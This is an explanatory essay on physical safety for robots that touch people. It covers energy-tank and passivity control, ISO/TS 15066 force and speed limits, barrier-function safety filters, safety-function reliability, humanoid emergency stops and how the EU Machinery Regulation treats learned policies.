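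Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis (2025), in *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction*, add that researchers still tend to study robot control, the prediction of human intentions and models of the human body separately. Testing one part alone can therefore miss failures that arise when the parts interact. For example, a compliant controller may work well until the system misinterprets a person's pulling away as a request to follow.

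Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, call for trials with sensor noise, hidden objects and conditions outside the training data. They want these to test whether the robot chooses a suitable fallback and stops being overcautious once the uncertainty has passed. They also ask researchers to report rare behaviour, because one unexplained lunge or force spike may outweigh many normal trials.

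## Can a passive robot still injure someone?

A passive robot can injure someone by hitting them, by trapping part of their body, or by touching them with something sharp or hot. Passivity limits the total energy the robot gives out, but injury depends more on how fast that energy arrives, how hard the robot presses and over how small an area.

### Impact

Suppose an energy tank starts with 50 J, and the policy uses all of it to accelerate a robot's hand with an effective mass of 4 kg. The hand reaches √(2 · 50/4) = 5 m/s. The robot stays passive because its tank held the 50 J from the start. At 0.25 m/s, the same hand would have only 0.125 J of kinetic energy.

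Engineers usually judge such speeds with the contact model behind ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The model treats the robot as a mass m_R, the body part as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot arrives at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum puts at m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then the masses have lost ½μv² of kinetic energy to the spring, where

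μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk)

The highest permitted speed is therefore the force limit divided by √(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the specification's values for twelve body regions. For hands and fingers, the force limit is 140 N, the stiffness is 75 N/mm and the effective mass is 0.6 kg. With the 4 kg robot, the reduced mass μ is 0.52 kg, and √(μk), the peak force per unit of impact speed, is 198 N·s/m. The specification doubles the force limit to 280 N for a brief impact, so the robot may hit a free hand at up to 1.4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the peak force would be about 990 N.

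The specification limits force on the face to 65 N and doesn't double that limit. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg, the maximum speed is only 0.16 m/s. Even a gentle contact at 0.25 m/s would produce 99 N.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the robot behave like a lighter one, which would permit higher speeds. They tested it in simulation. On a real robot, the motors would have to produce this effect before the force peaks, which it does in about 4 milliseconds in the hand example.

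### Limits based on pain

The force limits mark the onset of pain, not injury. In a January 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues trace the limits to a University of Mainz study and older German workplace recommendations. The Mainz researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The workplace recommendations supplied further measurements and criteria for a low risk of minor injury.

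These experiments give *quasi-static* limits, which apply to slow or sustained pressing. People tolerate more force in *transient* contact, which lasts less than half a second, so the specification sets the transient limits at least twice as high, except for the skull, forehead and face.

Pain normally begins before injury, so the limits are cautious for people like those in the experiment, but they are less reliable for anyone else. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a premature infant's head, which would need separate evidence. The specification states that its data are limited and open to revision, and Zanella and colleagues point to newer experiments that measured pain during impacts.

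Some older research used the energy that causes injury instead. The energy needed to fracture a skull varies less from test to test than the peak force does, so it is attractive as a limit. But the energy figures come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, so we can learn little from them about mild injuries.

### Clamping

Suppose the robot traps someone's hand against a table and presses with 150 N, which is above the 140 N limit. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the flesh compresses by 2 mm and stores 150²/(2 · 75,000) = 0.15 J. If the force builds up gradually, a tank that started with 2 J still has 1.85 J. Maintaining the force draws no more energy, as with any blocked joint.

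A smaller tank wouldn't solve this. To stop the press at 140 N, the tank could hold no more than 0.13 J at the moment of contact. An arm that has to overcome 5 N of friction would use up that energy in less than 3 cm of travel.

Clamping also makes impacts worse. A clamped body part can't recoil, so it acts as if it were infinitely heavy, and μ equals the robot's whole effective mass. The table applies the specification's values to the 4 kg robot, using transient limits for a free body part and quasi-static limits for a clamped one.

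| Body region | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Highest speed, free to recoil (m/s) | Highest speed, trapped (m/s) | Robot's energy at the trapped limit (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 1.42 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Chest | 140 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Face | 65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The specification is unclear about which column applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) show in their paper *ISO/TS 15066* that the specification first defines transient contact by whether the body part can recoil, and later adds that the contact must be short. Many robots back off as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a moment. This contact is too short to be quasi-static under the later definition, but it isn't transient under the first because the hand can't recoil.

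A guide from TÜV Austria, a testing company, counts contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw. Someone who followed that reading and used the mass of a free hand would let the 4 kg robot move at 1.42 m/s. In the model, a trapped hand would experience a force of 775 N at that speed. Kirschner and colleagues compared several such readings on four commercial robots and concluded that future revisions need to resolve the conflict.

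Zanella and colleagues find a related gap in the formula. For quasi-static contact, the specification lowers the force limit but still uses the mass of a free body part. That would allow 0.71 m/s for the hand, nearly three times the speed the model gives for a trapped hand. They recommend treating the body part's mass as infinite wherever clamping is possible.

### Sharp and hot tools

For a knife or a soldering iron, the right measure is pressure, not energy. A 4 kg robot hand moving a knife at 0.1 m/s carries 0.02 J, less than any energy in the table. A force of 20 N spread over a square centimetre is a firm touch, but on a tip of one square millimetre it produces a pressure of 2,000 N/cm². Zanella and colleagues similarly compare a needle and a foam ball, which can deliver equal energy with very different results.

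The specification covers only blunt contact and requires designers to avoid sharp contact. Kirschner and colleagues add that the injury depends on how long the contact lasts and whether the person can move away. A sharp edge may only graze a trapped hand if the contact is brief, but cut or stab it if the pressure continues.

Contact area affects blunt collisions too. For a given pressure limit, doubling the area doubles the permitted force and therefore the permitted speed. A robot could in principle turn a flat surface toward a person before contact, but Zanella and colleagues found no controller that does this.

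A hot tool can burn someone without moving. Heat isn't part of the product of contact force and velocity, so no energy tank or passivity proof accounts for it. Pagliarani and colleagues list heat, electricity, chemicals, clamping and sharp tools as hazards that need criteria beyond those for blunt contact. They also note that guarantees from energy-aware control usually concern stability, passivity or energy rather than an injury threshold.

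### What two masses and a spring leave out

Zanella and colleagues object that the standard model reduces a collision between a jointed arm and a human body to one dimension. The model has one mass on each side and one spring, and it stops at the first force peak.

When the 4 kg robot hits a free hand at 1.42 m/s, it carries 4.0 J, but the flesh holds only 0.52 J at the peak. The other 3.5 J remains in the moving robot and hand, and could drive the hand into the edge of a table or bend the wrist. The model includes neither injury. Zanella and colleagues call for models that include the chains of joints on both sides and several contacts at once. They also say that current standards hardly address long contact, such as carrying a load together, where repeated strain may cause the harm.

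Even within the model, the robot's effective mass is uncertain. The specification's formula is the mass of the load plus half the mass of all moving parts, which gives 5.5 kg for an unloaded Franka Panda arm. The true value can be higher or lower, depending on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues calculated it for poses throughout the Panda's workspace, in 20 directions each. The specification's formula gave speed limits 10 to 44% lower than the average limits from these calculated masses, depending on the body region.

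A robot has to move more slowly when it can't tell who or what it will hit. If it can't rule out trapping someone's face, it has to stay below about 0.10 m/s. If it could reliably tell that it would touch only an arm or torso that was free to move, it could go more than ten times as fast. That requires a perception system reliable enough for people's safety to depend on it, and the review describes current systems as too immature for most factories.

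### Caps on energy and power

The simplest remedy is to start the tank with less energy. However, even the smallest budget in the maze experiment, 4 J, could accelerate a 4 kg hand to 1.4 m/s. That speed is within the table's limit for a person's free hand, but it is almost nine times the limit for a face. The budget has to be low enough for the most sensitive body part within reach and account for energy that the tank didn't supply, such as a person's push or a stretched software spring.

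*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) describes an energy tank based on the specification's limit on transferred energy. According to Zanella and colleagues, the tank also counts the energy of a person's push, so that the push can't take the robot over the limit. The design caps the robot's entire kinetic energy at what the flesh can store, which in effect assumes that the person is trapped. This is safer than capping the transferred energy ½μv², but it makes the robot slower.

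Benzi and colleagues call the specification highly conservative because it assumes a collision with no rebound. Zanella and colleagues reply that the rebound happens after the force peak, so it doesn't affect the limit. Their derivation supports this, since it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the spring is fully compressed.

A power cap P_max, which scales down any command that would exceed it, prevents a sudden lunge but not a slow build-up of speed. At 0.6 W, a 4 kg mass without friction gains 6 J in ten seconds and reaches 1.7 m/s. With a damper of coefficient d, the motors can't push the speed above √(P_max/d), because at that speed the damper removes energy as fast as they can supply it. For 0.6 W and 4 N·s/m, this limit is 0.39 m/s.

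### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* enforces a limit directly. The designer writes the limit as a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the permitted region and zero on its boundary. The controller may then choose only commands u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. On the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall any further and the robot can't leave the region.

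Engineers use the inequality as a *safety filter* behind another controller. At each step, the filter replaces the controller's command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. For most robots the inequality is linear in the command, so a computer can find the closest command fast enough to do this at every step.

To cap the kinetic energy of a 4 kg mass at 0.125 J, one can take h = 0.125 − ½ · 4v² and α(h) = 10h. The total force F on the mass must then satisfy

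Fv ≤ 10(0.125 − 2v²)

At 0.2 m/s, the right-hand side is 0.45 W, so the force along the motion may be at most 2.25 N. At 0.25 m/s, that force must be zero or oppose the motion. F includes the person's force, so if someone pushes the mass along with 10 N at that speed, the motors have to brake with 10 N. The filter therefore needs a measurement of the push or a bound on it.

A filter can also have no permitted command left, for instance if the motors are too weak to brake in time. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, and they recommend teaching the policy about the limits early.

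### A tank with a power limit

Michel and colleagues used barrier functions to build the tank itself. Besides its energy level s, their tank has a flow ṡ, which follows the power requested by the controller with a short lag:

s̈ = k_f(u − ṡ)

Here u is the power the filter allows into the tank, which is negative when the tank supplies the robot. One barrier function keeps the outflow below P_max, and another keeps s above a minimum ε. Because of the lag, the tank's level can differ from the true energy account by up to P_max/k_f. The controller is still passive if k_f is large enough to keep this error below ε.

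In a test of the tank, a seven-joint KUKA arm pressed down on a surface with 10 N while sliding sideways, until a planning error carried it over the edge. Without the tank, it accelerated downward and hit the table. With 0.5 J available and a power cap of 0.6 W, it slowed to a smooth stop.

Michel and colleagues next varied the stiffness of a software spring, and their energy tank stayed within its limits of 4.5 J and 4.5 W. An earlier barrier-based tank stayed within the energy limit but had no power limit. When they set the power cap too high to take effect and let the stored energy run low, a classical tank still produced about twice the peak power of theirs because it cut the command abruptly.

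Finally, they capped the arm's kinetic energy at 0.5 J by recalculating the power limit at every step. The energy stayed below the cap, although the power briefly exceeded its changing limit a few times. This was expected because the barrier functions they used assume a fixed limit.

The tests show that the tank controls energy and power smoothly on real hardware. Whether it protects people depends on the limits, which Michel and colleagues took as given. The 0.5 J cap is almost four times the table's energy limit for a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues add that the design can't strictly enforce chosen upper limits on energy and power at the same time, so the design is harder to check against the specification.

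### A controller that pushes back

Cao and Tang's predictive controller, described in *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (June 2026), also has an energy tank, but it is meant to make a robot yield briefly to a push and then return to its planned position, even if the push continues. A hundred times a second, the controller plans the next 100 milliseconds and chooses a corrective force for the robot's hand. It also estimates any lasting outside force and cancels it.

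This feedback isn't necessarily passive, because part of the corrective force can add energy as the hand moves around a loop. Cao and Tang therefore added a passivity layer that multiplies the force by

s = min(1, [(E − E_min)/T + P_h]/P)

where P is the power the force would supply, E the tank's content, E_min its minimum and T the length of a step. P_h is the share of the person's power that the tank may store, which is zero by default. The total energy that the force supplies can then never exceed the tank's initial surplus plus whatever the person adds.

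The proof covers only this force. Cao and Tang state that it leaves out the torques that compensate for gravity, hold the hand's orientation and position the elbow, so it doesn't prove that the whole robot is passive at its interaction port.

On a simulated Franka arm under a repeated 15 N push, estimating the outside force cut the lasting position error from 2.73 to 0.033 mm. On a real UR5e arm holding a 1.5 kg weight, it cut the error from 1.5 to 0.023 mm. A person then pushed the tool six times with 12 to 24 N. Each push moved it 0.5 to 3.7 mm, and it returned to within 0.1 mm at most 2.9 seconds after release. These results are good evidence for the position control but not for the tank, which Cao and Tang ran only in a simulated check of the robot's interface code.

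Accurate position control could be dangerous in a clamping accident. If the planned position lay beyond a trapped hand, the controller would push harder against the hand, as it would against a load, until it reached its force cap. In the simulations the cap was 150 N, which is above the limit for a hand, and the tank wouldn't prevent this. In the push tests on the real arm the cap was 20 N, which would protect a trapped hand far better than the tank.

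### Should a safe action also be passive?

Califano and colleagues don't regard safety as a mathematical property of a controller, and they reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for it. For example, a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg that never exceeds 0.05 m/s or pushes with more than 20 N would stay within all the blunt-contact limits in the table, even if its controller kept generating energy.

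Califano and colleagues also see a circular pattern in some published designs. The designer starts with a passive controller, adds a safety rule that destroys the passivity, and then uses an energy tank to restore it. Califano and colleagues ask why anyone should make an action passive if it is already designed to be safe. They would rather use tanks to observe energy and power than to restore passivity automatically.

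The safety rule can itself make contact unstable. The policy for the 2 kg mass switched its spring between 50 and 200 N/m. The mass was stable at either stiffness, but the timing of the switches made its swings grow. A safety rule that softens a fast arm and stiffens a slow one could switch at similar moments if it reacted late.

A speed limit can have the same effect on a robot that balances on two wheels. If someone pushes the robot and it tips forward, the wheels have to speed up to get back underneath it. A filter that caps their speed may keep them from catching up, and the robot falls over.

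Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, show mathematically that adding a safety filter to a stabilising controller can cause unbounded motion, endless oscillation or new resting states away from the goal. Some of these resting states are stable, so the robot gets stuck there. Mestres and Mousavi (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, give a condition under which even a linear system with a single linear constraint has unbounded motions.

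Contact makes this more serious because the surroundings are unknown. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2021) explains that standard passive controllers with added limits are provably passive only while no limit is active. The proof therefore stops holding when the robot reaches a limit, which may be when a person is pushing it. Benzi and colleagues note a similar gap in ISO/TS 15066, which limits the energy of a collision but includes no analysis of whether the robot remains stable in contact.

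This is a good reason to prove something about the filtered controller as a whole, though not necessarily passivity. If the filter keeps speed and force within safe limits, an oscillation inside those limits may be only a nuisance. But a filter that caps only speed won't stop a slow oscillation from pressing harder and harder on a person's trapped arm. Passivity addresses that kind of growth, within the robot's passivity margin.

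Some designs therefore build in both safety and passivity. *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems* (2021) enforces a barrier condition and passivity together for robots that people steer remotely. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) lets any controller act inside the permitted region and guarantees passivity if the robot ends up outside it. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) notes that being stable with the filter on and stable with it off doesn't guarantee stability overall. It uses passivity to find a single storage function that covers both cases and proves stability.

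Kurtz and colleagues keep an arm away from poses in which it can't move its hand in every direction, such as when it is fully extended. Their controller also limits how the storage function may change, and it adjusts the planned motion whenever this limit conflicts with avoiding those poses. It stays passive even while the limit is active, and the calculation always has a solution. They demonstrated the controller on a simulated seven-joint arm. The proof assumes that the motors can produce any torque the controller commands.

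## Would a passivity proof count in a safety assessment?

A passivity proof could support a safety assessment, but it couldn't replace limits on force and speed, or evidence that the hardware enforcing them rarely fails. An assessor approves a machine in a particular application, and can do so without any proof about the policy if other equipment keeps the policy's mistakes from hurting anyone.

### From hazards to safety functions

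EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 requires the manufacturer to assess a machine's risks. The manufacturer describes how people will use the machine and how they might predictably misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each injury is. Removing a hazard by design takes priority over protective equipment, which takes priority over warnings. For an arm that hands parts to a worker, rounding the gripper's edges comes before adding a force monitor, and a warning sign comes last.

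A *safety function* is a protective task that the control system performs, such as stopping the arm when it moves too fast. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots themselves, requires more than 20 of these functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has separate sections on monitoring speed limits, on speed and separation monitoring, and on power and force limiting. Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose someone walks toward an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward them at 1 m/s, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake at a constant rate. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.64 m and the arm 0.25 m, so the stop has to begin when they are at least 0.89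 m apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the limits for each body part.

The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kg, a force of 50 N and a speed of 250 mm/s. Most industrial robots exceed these limits and belong to Class II, which has stricter requirements for controls. The classes don't account for the robot's job, so a Class I arm holding a scalpel could still cut someone badly.

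### How often may a safety function fail?

ISO 13849, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades reliability in performance levels from a to e. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, leaving people unprotected. The last column gives the failure-free running time that would demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time to one failure at that limit | Failure-free time needed |
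|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years | 34 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years | 114 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,142 years | 3,420 years |

Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on components instead of running a robot for 342 years. They lower the rate by adding a second channel and automatic fault checks. These figures cover random hardware faults. For software, the standard relies on a disciplined process of specifying, writing and testing the code. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, Class I robots usually need only level b.

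A large neural policy doesn't fit this scheme well. Nobody has failure data for its weights or can specify the correct output for every camera image. A fleet could supply statistics instead, since 1,000 robots running around the clock would accumulate three million hours in 125 days. But the result would hold only for that version of the policy and the conditions the fleet operated in, and the count would restart after each retraining.

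### Measuring a collision

ISO 10218-2 now contains the material from ISO/TS 15066, including its approach to contact limits. ISO/PAS 5672, *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), describes how to measure contact forces and pressures. The tester has the robot press against or strike a device fitted with force and pressure sensors. ISO's final draft separates the procedures for pinching and crushing from those for impacts. In one kind of impact test, the device can move when struck, as a free arm would. In the other, the device is fixed and the tester converts the result.

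ISO notes that the method leaves out friction, shearing and falls. The method also doesn't cover how to find contact hazards, and it applies only to professional settings, not to homes.

An arm that repeats one programmed path has a few places where it could trap or hit someone, and a tester can take measurements at each one. A learned policy may take a different path every time. The tester can instead ignore the policy and drive the arm at the highest speed its safety functions permit, in the poses where its effective mass is greatest. If those are the worst cases, the results hold for any policy run under the same limits.

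### An unproved policy behind a limiter

A limiter, a safety function that enforces a cap on speed or force, has to allow for the worst command the motors can carry out before the limiter reacts. The 4 kg robot hand from the previous section may hit a trapped human hand at no more than 0.26 m/s. If the motors can accelerate the robot hand at 5 m/s² and the limiter needs 20 milliseconds to act, the speed can rise by another 0.1 m/s, so the limiter has to trip at 0.16 m/s.

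A force limit needs a similar allowance. If the robot keeps pressing into a trapped hand at 0.05 m/s and the flesh has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force rises by 75 N in 20 milliseconds. The monitor has to trip at 65 N to keep the force below 140 N. The monitor would still be too slow for an impact, where the force peaks within a few milliseconds, so the speed limit has to cover that case.

Neither calculation depends on the policy, which could be a neural network of any size. The maker can therefore replace the policy without recalculating the limits, which is a strong argument for the arrangement.

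A policy can still do harm within its speed and force limits. It could offer someone a knife blade first, or open the gripper above their foot. The Machinery Regulation separately requires that no piece held by a machine fall or fly out. A designer might meet this requirement with a gripper that stays closed without power and a lock that prevents it from opening near people.

### A passivity layer as a safety function

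A seven-joint collaborative arm might run a camera-based policy with a passivity layer whose energy tank starts with 2 J. If the speed and force limiters already make the application safe, the layer doesn't need a safety rating. It may still be worth having because steadier contact means fewer emergency stops.

But if the risk assessment relies on the tank to limit energy, the layer and everything it depends on become safety functions.

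| Part | Safety-rated? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and its cameras | No | The energy limit holds for any command |
| Joint position sensors | Yes | A frozen reading hides the energy used |
| Torque measurement | Yes | The motors may not deliver the commanded torque |
| Energy count and cut-off | Yes | An error could leave the motors running |
| Initial budget and refilling | Yes | A larger budget permits more violent motion |
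| Brakes or gravity compensation | Yes | The arm could fall after the cut-off |

A sensor fault can make the energy count wrong without any visible sign. If a joint sensor freezes, the layer registers no movement and the tank stays full. A motor that supplies 10 N·m at 1 rad/s would then deliver 2 J uncounted in 0.2 seconds and keep going. A second position sensor would reveal the fault. If comparing the two takes 20 milliseconds, only 0.2 J goes uncounted.

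The energy count and a speed monitor both depend on the seven joint positions, but the energy count also needs seven torque signals. If each of these 14 signals failed dangerously and without detection once in ten million hours, together they would fail 1.4 times in a million hours, which exceeds the level d limit of one. Halving each rate would bring the total to 0.7 and leave 0.3 for the processor and brakes.

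The budget also raises a legal problem. The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A learned supervisor that refilled the tank whenever a task needed more energy would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A fixed refill that happens only when the arm is at rest and nobody is within reach would be easier to defend. Measuring how much energy the policy needs for its task wouldn't justify the budget either, because that measurement doesn't show how much energy a person can tolerate.

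The regulation also requires that neither hardware faults nor errors in the control logic lead to hazardous situations. A passivity proof is relevant to the logic because it shows that a correctly programmed tank works for every policy. It doesn't show that the programmers implemented the tank correctly or that the robot will detect a broken sensor.

No heading in ISO 10218-1 mentions passivity or energy tanks. The regulation's list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions, which could cover a software layer that enforces passivity. The list also includes energy limiters, but only those described in certain other clauses, one of which concerns explosions. A maker could still propose a tank as a safety function, but would have to justify it with its own analysis and tests because the robot standard has no section on tanks.

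### Robots that fall when switched off

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. Both requirements are hard to meet with a walking robot, which falls without power. But the regulation lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements. It also allows a stop with the motors still powered, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state.

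Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has a Category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it afterwards. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until Digit can stop without falling over. The robot also has a safety controller rated at level d. Neither the stop nor the controller keeps Digit upright if the battery or a leg motor fails.

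For an arm, the limiter can apply the brakes whatever the policy outputs. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, so the balance controller becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a neural network, the safety function depends partly on an unproved policy.

One solution would be a separate, simpler controller that only makes the robot kneel. It would have to work from whatever position the policy left the robot in, including mid-stride. A proved region of attraction would help, because the robot could switch to kneeling before leaving it. However, the largest robot arm with a completed proof of this kind had eight states, and a humanoid has dozens.

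ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, is still in preparation. According to the proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft under consultation, a stage normally followed by a public draft and a final vote. On 6 December 2026, Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) still described international safety standards for humanoids as under development.

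The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover household humanoids. A planned second part will deal with installing the robots in particular applications.

### Keeping humanoids away from people

Robot makers have mostly relied on keeping robots physically separate from people. At a Schaeffler car-parts factory, an earlier version of Agility Robotics' Digit robot carried baskets behind a plexiglass barrier because it couldn't detect people. The company's own account, *Built for the Real World*, says that the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety, and that the company later added external safety equipment.

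Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without that separation. The company says the robot monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

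Kneeling makes sense because a kneeling robot has less far to fall, but it takes time. Suppose a robot 1.75 m tall needs two seconds to kneel while a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot has to detect them about 5 m away to finish kneeling before a fall could reach them. If someone appears from behind a corner 3 m away, the robot has only 0.8 seconds. It would have to slow down near such corners, or sensors in the building would have to warn it. A promotional video shows that the response can work, but not how often it fails.

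Generative Bionics, an Italian company, instead covers its Gene.01 humanoid in a skin that senses force, contact and proximity, and keeps safety-critical control separate from the AI. The company plans its first shipyard tests for early 2027, so there is no workplace evidence yet.

Pressure to remove barriers is growing. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their safety cages within 18 months and warns that the standards are far from ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

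### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change that date. The *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from the Department for the Economy in Northern Ireland, where the regulation will also apply, confirms the date.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a component is built into a larger machine, the requirement covers only that component. A part-sorting policy whose commands pass through a conventional limiter therefore wouldn't trigger outside assessment, but a network that detects people and makes a robot kneel might.

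It depends on what "self-evolving" means. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that most deployed models have fixed parameters, but it takes the term to refer to a system's capabilities and not only to when the system learns. Its shorter post, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, concludes that even a pre-trained model may qualify if its behaviour adapts during operation. Intertek sells assessments, so a broad reading would bring it business, and its view doesn't bind regulators. In 2026 the European Commission's official guide existed only as draft chapters, which IBF Solutions warned could still change.

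The *Joint industry position* asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessments of AI systems by at least 24 months, but the July amendment contains no such delay.

The regulation also has rules for the controls of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- The controls must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- They must record data on safety-related decisions made by safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.
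- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The first rule is hard to apply to a vision-language-action policy, which may accept almost any written instruction. The task limits would have to come from outside the policy, for instance a fixed list of permitted instructions and a monitor that stops the arm at the edge of its workspace.

The amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The Commission must add these requirements through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on wording that doesn't exist yet.

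Under the amended AI Act, also on EUR-Lex, AI used solely for automation or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The limiter could therefore also affect a policy's legal status. A policy whose mistakes could injure someone would count as a safety component, but if an independent limiter makes those mistakes harmless, the maker has a good argument that the policy isn't one. To be high-risk, the policy must be a safety component and the product must belong to a category that is subject to outside assessment, though for some categories the maker can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. The British government expects few machines to meet both conditions for now.

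### Should standards accept proofs?

The best argument for proofs is that contact tests sample only some situations. A tester who never put a bottle in the integral-action robot's gripper would miss its growing oscillations, which a passivity analysis would reveal. A limiter would probably stop the arm before the swings became dangerous, but possibly while it was pressing against someone. Proofs based on a network's structure also hold for every retrained version.

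Supporters of tested limits can reply that force, pressure and speed are much more closely related to injury than passivity is. These limits apply to any policy and don't assume that people are passive. A standard that accepted passivity as sufficient would also have to accept the simulated arm with a 125,000 J tank.

Pagliarani and colleagues take a position between the two. They recommend compliant, energy-aware control for normal operation, with explicit limits on contact force where necessary. They write that formal guarantees are conditional on the models of contact and injury used to derive them. They want every safety claim to specify the users, task, environment and kinds of contact it covers.

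They also suggest that a robot predict a lower bound on its safety margin, and that trials check how often the true margin falls below it. Such checks are useful for choosing actions, but they can't replace a limiter. If the robot touched someone once a minute, a bound that failed in 1% of contacts would fail about once every 100 minutes.

For robot arms, tested limits on reliable hardware are the better basis for approval. A standard could still accept a passivity proof as evidence that contact won't set off growing oscillations, if the manufacturer declared the energy budget, the passivity margin and the sampling rate. The case for requiring proofs is stronger for walking robots, because their emergency stop depends on the controller continuing to work.
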